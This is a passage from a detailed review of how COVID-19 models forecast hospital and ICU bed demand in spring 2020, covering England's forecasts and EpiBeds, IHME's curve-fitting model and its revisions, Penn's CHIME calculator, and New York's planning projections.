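The team's figures suggested faster growth than the forecast assumed. With 163 patients in beds and 70 admissions the next day, critical care held at most 3.3 patients per daily admission, compared with 5.4 to 6.1 in the forecast for 31 March. A ratio of 3.3 or less implies that admissions were doubling in less than three days, although a single day's count is weak evidence. Growth slowed in the second half of March, so the forecast, which started with many admissions and increased them slowly, ended up near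 the right total.

The assumed stays were also too short. The median stay in the first wave was 12 days, according to the Intensive Care Society's *Recovery and Restitution of Critical Care Services during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), and the mean was about 14.5. This error barely affected the forecast for 31 March. With admissions doubling weekly, exponentially distributed stays averaging 14.5 days give 6.0 beds per daily admission, which is within the forecast's range. With steady admissions, the same assumptions would have produced forecasts 27% to 39% too low.

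The regional split was much less accurate than the national total. For London, the public version forecast 198 to 548 beds on 31 March, about a tenth of the forecast for England. London already had more than 100 patients in intensive care on 18 March, according to a paper for the prime minister quoted by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). One weekend in April, it had 1,127 of the 3,228 critical care patients (about 35%) on an internal NHS dashboard seen by the trade magazine HSJ. The dashboard total is so close to the COVID-19 peak that it probably leaves out most patients without COVID-19.

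### Whether critical care ran out

The paper of 18 March projected that London's 800 intensive care beds would be full in 15 days. At a doubling time of five days, 100 patients would become 800 after three doublings, leaving no beds for other patients.

By 23 March, the day the lockdown began, the modellers advising the government were more alarmed. *ICU and broader NHS capacity* (Whitty and Van Tam, 2020), an email exchange from that morning, records that they unanimously expected patients to exceed intensive care capacity in London within 7 to 10 days and in the rest of the UK within 10 to 16. They thought it was too late to prevent this in London, but that immediate action might just prevent it elsewhere in England.

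Whether the forecasts were right depends on whether capacity means the beds available in February or the number after hospitals expanded. London's 1,127 patients exceeded its 1,041 February critical care beds, much as the Cambridge model had warned, but HSJ reported that hospitals there had by then expanded to about 1,550 beds. The rest of England had 2,101 patients and 3,081 February beds. Birmingham and the Black Country had 223 patients and 175 February beds, so the warning about the Midlands was right for at least part of the region.

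McCabe and colleagues estimated that England normally had 817 critical care beds to spare. COVID-19 patients would have filled those by about 27 March if occupancy was doubling every four days. The number of available critical care beds peaked at 5,814 in April, according to *State of Care*, a report by the health and care regulator, CQC.

Beds equipped for mechanical ventilation are counted separately, and some were outside normal ICUs. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* (Mateen, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) found that patients of all kinds never filled more than 62% of these beds nationally, but 23 of the 125 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, filled all of theirs on at least one day. The study also found that the official critical care count was flawed, because the separate figures for intensive care and high dependency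 beds, which hospitals began reporting on 27 April, did not add up to the critical care figure reported at the same time.

McCabe and colleagues calculated that, with recommended staffing levels and the usual number of emergency patients, even the expanded system could take only 2,627 COVID-19 patients in critical care, about 470 fewer than it had at the peak. Beds were available at the peak, but each nurse looked after more patients than recommended, so the care was not what the NHS normally provides. Far fewer people also came to hospital with other illnesses.

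### EpiBeds

By the end of the first wave, England had thousands of records of completed hospital stays, which Overton and colleagues used in EpiBeds. The model links an SEIR epidemic model to a set of hospital compartments, which group patients by where they are now and how their stay will end. It splits new hospital patients into those who will recover without intensive care, those who will enter it, and those who will die without it. It splits ICU patients into those who will leave the unit alive and those who will die there.

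Doctors cannot know these outcomes at admission, but the model requires only the share of patients in each group and the group's average time in bed. A more common design puts all ICU patients in one compartment with two exits, one for death and one for recovery. This gives both kinds of patient the same average stay, even if their recorded stays differ.

In the first wave, the average stay was 15.9 days for survivors and 11.8 for patients who died. If a modeller sets the two exit rates from these averages, patients leave at a daily rate of 1/15.9 + 1/11.8 = 0.148. The model then underestimates the average stay, at 6.8 days instead of 14.5, and overestimates the share of patients who die, at 57% instead of 34%.

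Overton and colleagues fitted the model to four daily series: hospital admissions, all occupied hospital beds, occupied ICU beds and hospital deaths. They took the lengths of stay from patient records, correcting for the way recent patients appear in such data only if their stay was short. They then used the fit to estimate the transmission rate and the share of patients taking each route. The transmission rate could change only on chosen dates, such as the start of a lockdown, and three weeks before the data ended.

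Even four series were not enough to determine the shares. Several combinations fitted the data well, as Ritter and colleagues also found with Lombardy. The researchers solved this problem by tying the ICU death rate closely to patient records, which covered more than 90% of ICU admissions.

An estimated 12% of hospital patients entered intensive care in both waves, at the low end of published estimates, which ranged from 9% to 49%. In the first wave, another 32% died without entering intensive care, accounting for almost nine in ten hospital deaths. Overton and colleagues say that most of these patients were frail and that intensive care was unsuitable for them.

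Length of stay was much less stable. The overall mean fell from 14.5 days in the first wave to about 10.6 in the second, so a forecaster who still used the spring figure in the autumn would have overestimated the ICU beds needed by about 37%, assuming steady admissions. The average for survivors fell from 15.9 days to 8.6, while the average for patients who died rose from 11.8 to 15.3. Better treatment and younger patients may explain both changes.

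### When EpiBeds was accurate

EpiBeds assumes that transmission stays unchanged, and its accuracy depended largely on whether that was true. In the twice-monthly test on 2020 data, the forecasts were reliable after mid-April and into the summer, while the epidemic shrank steadily. The model also forecast the renewed rise in late summer well. But at the end of England's second lockdown, in early December, it missed the change of direction completely. Overton and colleagues expected this error, since everyone knew contacts were about to increase.

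Some failures had other causes. The 15 April forecast, made after the peak, was well above the numbers that followed. The model could not fit all four of its data series at once, and it underestimated how far the lockdown had cut transmission. Early estimates of length of stay, inconsistent reporting and a changing mix of patients may all have contributed. In September and October infections spread from younger to older people, whom doctors moved to intensive care less often. Forecasts were then too high for ICU beds and too low for deaths. A correct growth rate would not have prevented these errors, because the model has no age groups.

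These forecasts were reconstructions, but in *Short-term forecasts to inform the response to the Covid-19 epidemic*, Funk, Abbott and colleagues scored the forecasts that modellers actually submitted to the government between 24 March and 14 July. The 11 models included LSHTM's exponential model and one from Manchester with the same structure as EpiBeds. Most of the models misjudged the timing and height of the peak in early April.

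Two weeks ahead, almost every model usually did better than a forecast of no change. The advantage was less clear one week ahead, because occupancy changes slowly. Forecasts of ICU beds tended to be too high, and their prediction intervals were less reliable than those for deaths or new hospital patients, even after the researchers combined the models. This was partly because each group estimated length of stay separately, from different data. Funk and colleagues caution that the epidemic was declining for nearly the whole period, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would perform in a new surge.

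## The IHME model in the United States: from a curve of deaths to beds

On 26 March 2020, a week after the London School's first forecast for England, the Seattle-based Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) published four-month forecasts of hospital demand for every American state. IHME is part of the University of Washington, whose hospitals had asked when COVID-19 patients would overwhelm them. *New COVID-19 forecasts* projected that 41 states would need more ICU beds than they had available, and that 11 might have to increase their ICU beds by 50% or more.

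IHME based its model on deaths because its researchers thought deaths were more completely reported than cases, whose counts depended on how much each state tested. They also avoided compartmental models. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, those models projected millions of deaths, and most could not predict when deaths would peak and decline. In Wuhan, strict distancing had brought new infections close to zero when fewer than 0.5% of residents had a confirmed infection.

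### A bell curve of daily deaths

The researchers assumed that cumulative deaths in each place, as a share of its population, follow an S-shaped curve called the Gaussian error function:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

The function erf rises from −1 long before the peak to 1 long after it, so D rises from 0 to p. The final death rate is p, the day on which daily deaths peak is β, and α sets the speed of the rise. Differentiating gives the daily deaths:

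d(t) = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t−β)²)

This is the bell curve of the normal distribution. Because t − β is squared, the formula gives the same number of deaths ten days after the peak as ten days before it, so projected deaths fall exactly as fast as they rose, whatever values the researchers fitted.

In the bell curve, the daily growth rate of deaths is 2α²(β − t), which drops by the same amount every day, so after the peak deaths fall by a larger proportion each day. Epidemics under lockdown rarely behave this way. When restrictions cut transmission to a new, lower level, deaths eventually decline at a roughly constant rate, for example halving every week or two.

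In its first national forecast, IHME projected a total of 81,114 deaths, with daily deaths passing 2,300 in the second week of April. A single bell curve with that peak and total has a standard deviation of 14 days and falls below 10 deaths a day about 46 days after the peak, around the end of May. IHME, which added up separate curves for the states, projected that daily deaths would fall below 10 between 31 May and 6 June.

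### What Wuhan supplied

In late March the American data showed only the rising side of the curve, from which it is hard to tell when the peak will come. Suppose daily deaths are growing at a rate g and will peak in T days. The growth rate falls in a straight line from g to zero, so it averages g/2, and daily deaths at the peak are e^(gT/2) times today's. If g is 0.2 a day, moving the peak from 20 days away to 27 doubles its height, from 7.4 to 14.9 times today's deaths.

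IHME took the missing information from Wuhan, the only place where a large epidemic had already ended. Daily deaths there peaked 27 days after strict distancing began. For each state, the researchers counted the days between when deaths passed 0.31 per million people and when distancing measures began. They used the Wuhan data to convert this delay into a peak date in one version of the model and a final death rate in another, and combined the two versions. Forecasts for the next few days followed the state's own data, while longer-range forecasts relied more on Wuhan's.

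The model counted four measures: school closures, business closures, stay-at-home orders and severe travel restrictions. The more days a state went without them, the later the model placed its peak. A day with one measure counted as two-thirds of a day without any, a day with two as one-third, and a day with three or four as zero. IHME acknowledged that these weights were arbitrary. It also assumed that states would adopt any missing measures within a week, and that three of the four would be enough for a state's epidemic to follow the same course as Wuhan's, although Wuhan had used all four.

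Only 27 states had enough deaths for the researchers to fit a curve. For the other states, they used case counts to estimate when deaths would pass the threshold, and started the curve at that point.

### From deaths to ICU beds

A simulation then worked backwards from each forecast death to the hospital patients it implied:

1. It gave the person who died an age, using the average pattern in Italy, China, South Korea and the United States.
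2. It placed that person's hospital admission 8 or 10 days before the death, depending on age.
3. It added patients who would survive, using the number of admissions per death in each age group, averaged over Italy, China and the United States.
4. It sent a share of the patients in each age group to intensive care. The shares came from an early American report in which 122 of 509 hospital patients, or 24%, had needed it.
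5. It kept survivors in hospital for 12 days, or 8 days if they had needed intensive care, and counted the filled beds.

The American report included 509 admissions and 46 deaths, or 11.1 admissions per death. If 24% of admitted patients needed intensive care for an average of 8 days, each death corresponded to 11.1 × 0.24 × 8 = 21 ICU bed-days. The forecasts implied somewhat fewer, probably because the model averaged the American ratio of admissions to deaths with lower ones from abroad.

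Several of these choices pulled in opposite directions:

| Assumption | First release | Later evidence | Effect on the ICU forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions per death | 11.1 | 7.1, then about 4 | Too high |
| ICU share of admissions | 24% | 12% in England, 19% in France | Probably too high |
| ICU stay | 8 days | 13 days | Too low |
| Decline in deaths | As fast as the rise | Slower in New York | Too low after the peak |
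| Beds taken by other patients | Usual number | Far fewer | Shortage too large |

The ICU share is the least certain entry, because American hospitals may admit patients to intensive care more readily than European ones. The eight-day stay for intensive care patients was implausible even in March. Combined with the 12-day average for all survivors, it implied that patients who never needed intensive care stayed 15 days, so the sickest survivors in the simulation went home a week before the others. The eight-day figure was also a median rather than a mean.

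### The forecast shortage and its revisions

IHME expected demand at the peak, in the second week of April, to exceed the available ICU beds by 17,380 (95% interval 2,432 to 57,955). The projected shortage was about a quarter of all the ICU beds in the country. IHME calculated it state by state, so spare beds in one state did not offset a shortage in another.

The upper limit of this interval is 24 times the lower one, whereas the ratio for total deaths is about four. Subtracting a fixed number of available beds from demand magnifies any percentage error. In a later release, Michigan needed 1,158 ICU beds and was 416 short, which means it had 742 available. If demand had been 10% lower, the shortage would have been 28% smaller.

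IHME revised the forecast every few days. Manchester Ink Link carried its explanation of the largest April revision in *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, and also reprinted the note of 2 April. The last row comes from *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2020 paper by IHME's forecasting team.

| Release | Total deaths | Deaths on the peak day | ICU beds at the peak | ICU beds short | ICU beds per death on the peak day |
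|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | Over 2,300 | – | 17,380 | – |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 2,644 | 39,727 | 19,863 | 15 |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 3,130 | 29,210 | 16,323 | 9 |
| Late April | 60,308 | Almost 3,500 | 18,269 | 9,356 | 5 |

The forecast of peak ICU demand fell by more than half in about three weeks, while the forecast of deaths on the peak day rose. The whole fall therefore came from changes in how the model converted deaths to beds.

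On 5 April IHME cut the number of admissions per death from 11.1 to 7.1 and raised the ICU stay from 8 days to 13. With the ICU share unchanged at 24%, these changes almost cancel out, giving 7.1 × 0.24 × 13 = 22 ICU bed-days per death against 21 before. Yet the ICU forecast fell by 26%, probably because IHME now used each state's own ratio of admissions to deaths where it had data on at least 50 deaths, and the worst-hit states had ratios below 7.1. The forecast for all hospital beds, which the longer ICU stays did not raise, fell by 46%.

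The death model changed on the same day. By then, seven regions of Italy and Spain had passed their peaks, sooner after distancing began than Wuhan had. This moved the forecast peak earlier in several states. IHME also dropped the version that tied the final death rate to distancing, because it had predicted poorly in tests on data the researchers had held back.

By late April, IHME was forecasting shortages in ten states and the District of Columbia, down from 41 states. New York and New Jersey accounted for about four-fifths of the total shortage. One of the ten states was Wyoming, the only state that still had too few deaths to fit a curve. IHME nevertheless forecast 243 deaths there, with an interval of 44 to 948, and a shortage of 106 ICU beds.

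IHME also calculated bed shortages by assuming that other patients would fill their usual share of beds. But hospitals cancelled operations, and people stayed away. ProPublica cites a federal estimate that emergency room visits fell by 42% in the early weeks. It also reports that Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, expanded from 4,000 beds to 6,000 within two weeks. A forecast shortage could therefore be too large even if the forecast of COVID-19 patients was right.

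### Why admissions per death fell from 11 to 4

Christopher Murray, IHME's director, told ProPublica that the ratio had fallen to about four by early summer. He thought doctors had at first admitted anyone they believed had COVID-19, and later only people who needed at least oxygen. In its statement of 5 April, IHME (2020) had offered another reason: crowded hospitals, such as those in New York, were turning away some moderately ill patients. If so, the lower ratio partly reflected a shortage of beds, and a model fitted to it would understate demand.

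Chance cannot easily explain the first drop. With only 46 deaths, random variation could have put the ratio between about 8 and 15, but 7.1 is below that range.

The delay between admission and death probably mattered more. While an epidemic is growing, the deaths recorded so far come from an earlier, smaller group of admissions. If admissions double every five days and deaths follow eight days later, the apparent ratio of admissions to deaths is three times the true one, so a true ratio of 4 would look like 12. As growth slowed, the apparent ratio would have fallen towards 4 even if doctors had treated patients the same way throughout. Deaths in nursing homes lowered the ratio further because they raised the death count but not the number of hospital admissions.

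The new ratio of 7.1 admissions per death was uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 12.7. It came from 16,352 admissions and 2,908 deaths, which give a simple ratio of 5.6. IHME's figure was higher because its pooling method gave small states more weight than their share of deaths. States with few deaths had to use a pooled ratio, and some made expensive decisions with it. Hawaii's forecast used a ratio from seven other places with far more cases. Officials there consulted the IHME model when considering whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention center into wards, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*.

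### New York's ICU beds

Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, compared every IHME forecast of ICU beds in New York State from 25 March to 5 June with the recorded numbers. IHME's forecasts for 1 April, issued between 25 and 31 March, were far too high. None of their 95% intervals contained the actual number, although the intervals were about 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide.

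These forecasts extended no more than a week ahead, and IHME found in its note of 2 April that its first release had predicted New York's daily deaths fairly accurately up to 1 April. Most of the error in the bed forecasts must therefore have come from converting deaths to beds, especially from the ratio of 11.1.

From the third week of April, the forecasts were too low rather than too high. In late April they predicted that New York's ICUs would be empty of COVID-19 patients by mid-May. The bell curve makes such a forecast almost unavoidable. On 2 April, IHME expected New York's deaths to peak at 855 a day on 10 April and to total 16,261. A bell curve with those values has a standard deviation of 7.6 days and falls below one death a day by 8 May. By early summer, more than 30,000 people in the state had died.

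IHME had noticed by then that deaths in New York were staying near their peak for much longer than in Madrid. For places with at least 18 days of data, it replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 identical curves whose peaks were two days apart. This allowed a long plateau and some asymmetry, but once the last of the 13 curves has peaked, their sum also falls faster every day. The fixed ICU stay of 13 days made projected bed use fall too fast as well, because it emptied every bed within two weeks of the last admission, whereas some real patients stayed for a month or more.

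Chin and colleagues argue that exaggerated bed forecasts did harm. They cite New York's directive of 25 March, under which hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free up beds. IHME's model can hardly have caused the directive, since it was released publicly a day later and the state was already planning with much higher figures of its own.

### A check against Europe

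The late-April paper also covered Europe, where several epidemics had already peaked. By then IHME had data on most of the Italian deaths, so the Italian figures show how well the model converted deaths to beds, almost independently of the death forecast.

| Place | IHME estimate of peak ICU beds | 95% interval | Recorded peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 3,715 | 3,666 to 3,767 | About 1,400 |
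| Italy | 6,681 | 6,630 to 6,825 | About 4,100 |
| United Kingdom | 10,646 | 6,947 to 31,240 | About 3,100 in England |

Lombardy's shortage of beds probably explains only part of a gap this large. Many people there also died without entering intensive care, as in England. A model that applies a general ratio to deaths projects ICU beds for these people even though they never used them.

The narrow intervals for Italy show a separate weakness. Almost no uncertainty remained about future deaths, and the interval for beds became very narrow as a result. IHME had evidently allowed for very little uncertainty in converting deaths to beds, although its estimate of admissions per death had just fallen by a third.

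The British estimate was also wrong because some of the UK deaths it was based on were still forecasts. IHME put the peak in hospital use on 20 April, eight days after the number of critical care patients in England peaked.

The model did better on New York's total hospital beds. Its late-April estimate of the peak was 17,346, and the actual maximum was just under 19,000, according to ProPublica. New York was one of the states whose own hospital data IHME had received.

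### Intervals that were too narrow

Chin and colleagues also checked how often New York's daily deaths fell inside IHME's 95% intervals, for forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead.

| Forecasts issued | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 24 to 31 March | 54.3% |
| 3 April to 3 May | 74.0% |
| From 4 May | 52.6% |

Coverage rose in April mainly because IHME made the intervals much wider. In March it had derived them from how well the curve fitted cumulative deaths. Each cumulative count includes all the earlier ones, so the points lie close to a smooth curve and make the fit look more certain than it is. From 5 April IHME based the intervals on the model's errors in predicting data that had not been used to fit it.

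The fall in May may be partly due to the data. IHME used death counts from *The New York Times*, which jumped when the newspaper began including probable COVID-19 deaths on 7 May. The five death counts that Chin and colleagues examined differed substantially from day to day. None of the four models they tested did well. Across all four, only 10.2% of forecasts were within 10% of the death count that the model's developers had used. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory came closest to the intended 95% coverage, but its forecasts began only on 16 April.

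### The critics and IHME's replies

Roman Marchant, one of Chin's co-authors, had led an earlier check of the death forecasts that did not examine the model's assumptions. Nicholas Jewell and colleagues, from Berkeley and Imperial College London, were among the critics who did, and they called it "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US* quotes their criticism. The model did not represent infections or susceptible people, so it could not calculate what would happen if a state reopened. Quartz also reports the biologist Carl Bergstrom's explanation of how the error function produces a bell-shaped curve.

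KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reports that critics also complained that the forecasts kept jumping. This objection is strong when the revisions go well beyond the stated intervals, as they did for New York's ICU beds, but revision alone is a weak objection to a model that takes in new data every few days.

Murray replied that "all models are flawed" and that IHME's had come closest to being accurate, according to Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy*. IHME's note of 2 April gave his claim some support, showing that reported national deaths in the first week had closely followed its first forecast. Its researchers also pointed out that they published wide ranges and advised hospitals to plan for the upper part.

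Another defence is that the model's projections were conditional, because every release assumed that states would adopt distancing measures and keep them in place. In the early-April releases, the assumed end date was the end of May. This would excuse a forecast that went wrong in June because states had reopened, but it does little to excuse the late-April forecast of about 60,000 deaths in the whole first wave. The country passed that number before the end of April, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, and had more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July. According to the same article, the model reportedly influenced White House decisions.

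### The May rebuild

On 4 May IHME replaced the model for the United States. The new version still estimated deaths with a curve, but then fitted an SEIR model to the result, as Sudhakar and colleagues describe. Transmission could now vary with people's movements, testing, temperature and population density, so the model could project a resurgence. Forecast deaths up to 4 August rose to 134,475 (interval 95,092 to 242,890), more than twice the late-April figure.

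In its announcement, IHME (2020) attributed the increase mainly to rising mobility and to the easing of restrictions that it expected in 31 states by 11 May. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni objected in Timmerman Report's *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (2020) that Murray had talked about mobility without mentioning at the same time that IHME had rebuilt its model. IHME did say in the announcement that the forecasts came from a new hybrid model, and it quoted Murray calling that model the basis for the new estimate. But it put mobility first, and a reader could easily have concluded that behaviour alone had doubled the expected deaths. Much of the increase probably came from dropping a curve that had forced projected deaths to fall to zero by early summer.

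The rebuild corrected the long-range death forecast, but there is little sign that it improved the bed forecasts. The only direct evidence is Chin and colleagues' comparison for New York, which ends on 5 June. They report that the ICU forecasts began to match the recorded numbers by early May, but also that the forecasts stayed systematically too low into early June. Demand fell throughout that period, and forecasting is easiest when demand is falling.

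Forecasts of deaths can be checked over a longer period. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), which presents a rival model, compares 12-day forecasts of deaths in each state on six dates between May and September. IHME's average error fell from 147 deaths on 5 May to 61 on 9 June, then rose to 106 on 25 August. The rival model's error was smaller on all six dates, and was 36 deaths on 25 August.

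## New York and Philadelphia: compartmental models as hospital planning tools

IHME published forecasts for whole states, not individual hospitals. On 14 March 2020 Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group in Philadelphia, released an online calculator that managers could use to estimate how many patients their own hospital would receive, the COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics (CHIME). In the same weeks New York State was planning with several outside models, and Governor Andrew Cuomo announced their results at his daily briefings. In both places, the peak number of patients was far lower than the models had projected.

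### How CHIME works

CHIME runs the SIR equations in one-day steps. Hospital managers cannot observe the number of infections or the transmission rate, so the tool calculates both from numbers they can count or guess.

To estimate current infections, it divides the hospital's COVID-19 patients by its market share, which is the share of the region's patients it expects to treat, and by the share of infected people who need hospital care. Penn's three Philadelphia hospitals had 13 COVID-19 patients in late March. With a market share of 15% and a hospital share of 2.5%, that gives

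13 / (0.15 × 0.025) ≈ 3,470 infections

Health officials had confirmed 157. For the transmission rate, the user enters a doubling time of T days. Code for Philly's *The Model*, written by the volunteer programmers who helped to develop the tool, gives the conversion:

g = 2^(1/T) − 1

β = g + γ

Here g is the daily growth rate of infections while nearly everyone is susceptible, and the recovery rate γ is 1/14. A doubling time of six days gives g = 0.122, β = 0.194 and an R₀ of 2.71. The user can enter a percentage reduction in social contact, which lowers β by the same percentage. Halving contacts cuts the reproduction number to 1.36 and lengthens the doubling time to 27.5 days.

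CHIME then multiplies each day's new infections by the hospital's market share and by the proportions of infected people who need a hospital bed, an ICU bed or a ventilator. It plots daily admissions and, using an assumed length of stay, the number of occupied beds. According to Code for Philly's *Model Parameters*, the default ICU stay of nine days came from about 4,000 earlier Penn patients with respiratory failure, because the developers did not know how closely treatment abroad resembled their own.

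CHIME calculates infections from the number of current patients, so an error in the hospital share cancels out at first and matters only when immunity begins to slow the epidemic.

In its launch announcement, Penn Medicine (2020) called the doubling time the most influential input. The fixed 14-day infectious period increases that influence. With it, a doubling time of two days requires an R₀ of 6.8, compared with 3.1 for a five-day infectious period, which would also mean fewer people infected at once.

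Penn Medicine's *Explore CHIME parameters* (2020) describes how the team checked its inputs against local data after a week of admissions. Assuming that tests found 10% of infections, the team halved its estimate of the share of infected people who needed hospital care, from 5% to 2.5%, to match the number of patients. The data alone could not justify that choice, because a 5% share would have fitted equally well if tests had found 20% of infections. A six-day doubling time fitted only slightly better than a four-day one, so the team kept both. Over 30 days of unchecked growth, a four-day doubling time leads to nearly six times as many patients as a six-day one.

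### Philadelphia's best and worst cases

In *Locally Informed Simulation to Predict Hospital Capacity Needs During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues used CHIME to project demand at the three hospitals from 23 March. They ran 1,000 simulations for each doubling time and drew the other inputs from plausible ranges. The projections cover COVID-19 patients only. The R₀ values in the table are based on a 14-day recovery time.

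| | Worst case | Base case | Best case | Existing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2 days | 6 days | 10 days | |
| Implied R₀ | 6.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | |
| Peak hospital beds | 12,650 | 4,467 | 3,131 | 1,045 |
| 95% interval | 5,072 to 25,348 | 1,738 to 8,966 | 908 to 4,707 | |
| Peak ICU beds | 1,608 | 487 | 338 | 253 |
| 95% interval | 386 to 3,596 | 116 to 1,106 | 60 to 576 | |
| Peak ventilators | 599 | 170 | 118 | 183 |
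| Days until hospital peak | 20 | 56 | 73 | |

Penn's six hospitals had a combined peak of about 400 COVID-19 patients in late April, according to Graff in *COVID Portraits*. Even if all of them had been in the three Philadelphia hospitals, the best case would have been about eight times too high. The true factor was probably nearer 13. Corcoran, Ramsey and colleagues, in *Patterns in the Pandemic*, counted 1,576 COVID-19 patients in 28 large hospitals across the region at the peak on 24 April, and 15% of that is about 240. The spring peak for all of Pennsylvania was 3,017 patients, according to *Impact of the COVID‐19 pandemic on Pennsylvania and its healthcare system*, which is fewer than the best case for the three hospitals.

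The assumptions about severity do not explain the error. Weissman and colleagues assumed that 2.5% of infected people would need hospital care and 16% of those would need intensive care, or 4 ICU admissions per 1,000 infections, slightly below the English and French figures. They also assumed an ICU stay of eight days, which was too short and lowered the projection. If a quarter of Penn's patients were in intensive care at the peak, as in New York, the six hospitals had around 100 ICU patients. That is inside the best-case interval only because the interval is so wide, from 60 to 576.

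The problem was the projected size of the epidemic. Weissman and colleagues represented distancing by a longer doubling time, but an epidemic that doubles every ten days is still growing, and with an R₀ of 2.0, about 80% of the population eventually catches the virus. The reproduction number actually fell below 1, which none of the three scenarios included. The projected peaks were also too far ahead for the tool, which limits its display to 30 days because, according to its documentation, users should project only a few weeks ahead. The base-case peak was 56 days away.

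The choice of compartments also affected the projections. Weissman and colleagues entered similar inputs into two other online calculators, both with an additional compartment for exposed people. The peak number of infected people was 25% lower in one and 36% lower in the other, where the peak came at 116 days instead of 63.

CHIME projections made in April were closer, but still put the peak too high and too late. The Philadelphia Citizen ran the tool for the city and its Pennsylvania suburbs with data from 10 April, when 1,231 COVID-19 patients were in hospital. The tool projected a peak of nearly 8,500 patients on 26 May if contacts fell by 30%, and more than 3,200 on 5 June if they fell by 45%, the new default. The actual peak came two weeks after 10 April, at about half the lower projection.

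With a six-day doubling time, contacts must fall by 63% before infections start to decline. The 45% default was in line with Google's location data, which showed a 43% drop in time spent at workplaces in Philadelphia. But people evidently reduced transmission by more than they reduced their time at work, perhaps because they also avoided crowds and washed their hands more. The CHIME team called its translation of policies into percentages an "educated guess".

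Fitting a model to the latest admissions solves this problem only after a delay. In *Continuously Updated Forecasting of SARS-CoV-2 in a Regional Health System*, Finch and colleagues (2022) refitted an SEIR model every week to forecast admissions for Kaiser Permanente in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C. Their two-week forecasts were 2.6 times too high on 31 March and 1.9 times too high on 7 April. They improved from mid-April, once the data reflected distancing.

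Penn's managers used the projections to justify cancelling non-urgent surgery, refusing some transfers from other hospitals and buying ventilators. They also persuaded the state to let construction continue on a new hospital building so that 119 beds would be ready early. Graff reports that Penn never needed this extra space.

Some of the other preparations were useful because patients were spread unevenly. Corcoran and colleagues found that COVID-19 patients filled 5.7% of beds at the peak in one of the region's hospitals and 50% in another. WHYY's *A COVID-19 snapshot* reported that Penn had to turn areas such as a recovery unit into critical care space, even though the group as a whole had ICU beds free. A regional projection multiplied by a fixed market share cannot show which hospital will fill up.

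### New York's planning figures

New York State had 53,000 hospital beds and 3,000 ICU beds before the surge. The table shows the needs Cuomo announced and the number of COVID-19 patients on 10 April, near the peak.

| Date | Hospital beds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 23 March | 110,000 | 18,000 to 37,000 beds |
| 24 March | Up to 140,000 | Up to 40,000 beds |
| 1 April, less distancing | 110,000 | 37,000 ventilators |
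| 1 April, more distancing | 75,000 | 25,000 ventilators |
| Recorded on 10 April | 18,569 | 4,908 beds |

The recorded figures come from The New York Times' *Virus Deaths Mount, but N.Y. Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals So Far* (2020). The highest projection was 7.5 times the recorded figure for hospital beds and 8.1 times for ICU beds. The state expected 29% of its hospital patients to be in intensive care, and 26% were, so nearly all of the ICU error came from overestimating the number of people in hospital.

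COVID-19 patients never filled the state's 53,000 hospital beds, but those in intensive care outnumbered its original ICU beds by more than 60%. The warning that New York would run out of normal intensive care capacity was correct, but the projected size of the shortage was wrong.

The public record only partly identifies the models behind these figures. At his briefing on 10 April, in a transcript by Rev (2020), Cuomo listed three sources:

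- Columbia University had projected a need for 136,000 beds in New York City alone.
- The consulting firm McKinsey had projected 110,000 statewide, or 55,000 in a moderate scenario.
- IHME had projected 73,000 statewide.

McKinsey probably supplied the figure of 110,000 beds announced on 22 March, since the numbers match. The origin of the 140,000 figure is less clear. It is close to Columbia's estimate, but that covered only the city. IHME cannot have supplied either number, because it had not yet released its model.

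Jeffrey Shaman, who led Columbia's modelling, told Newsday that the models "aren't forecasts, they're projections", because people could still change the outcome. Cuomo sometimes made the same distinction. On 27 March he asked only how the state would get to 140,000 beds (Rev, *Andrew Cuomo New York Coronavirus Briefing March 27*), but the next day he described that number as a "worst case scenario" that the state might never reach (Rev, 2020).

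### Why the figures were too high

On 24 March Cuomo said that new infections were doubling about every three days and that "we're not slowing it", according to CNN (2020). Griffin (2020) reported that Cuomo expected the peak in 14 to 21 days. At that rate, the number of patients would grow 25-fold in 14 days and 128-fold in 21. The gap between 18,569 patients and 140,000 is just under three doublings, or about nine more days of growth.

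Growth in March really was fast, and the mistake was to expect it to continue. Cuomo acknowledged that more testing raised the number of confirmed cases, but hospital counts rose quickly too. The hospital group Northwell Health went from 49 COVID-19 patients on 16 March to 3,425 on 7 April, according to ProPublica, which is an average doubling time of 3.6 days.

On 24 March it was too early to see the effect of the restrictions. New York's stay-at-home order had taken effect two days earlier, and people typically entered hospital about ten days after infection, so most patients admitted that day had caught the virus around the middle of the month. Cuomo's statement that the state was not slowing the epidemic therefore described transmission before the order.

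The projections also relied on uncertain estimates of the share of infected people who would need hospital care. On 17 March Cuomo said that 15% to 19% of people who tested positive were in hospital, according to Rev's *Andrew Cuomo New York Coronavirus Briefing Transcript March 17*. By mid-April about 20% of adults in New York City had antibodies. From this, Nathaniel Hupert, a public health researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine, estimated that only about 2% of infected people had gone to hospital. Anyone who applied the share of confirmed cases to all infections would have overestimated admissions by a factor of seven to ten. A Harvard model made a similar assumption, that 19% of infected people under 65 and 28.5% of older people would need hospital care.

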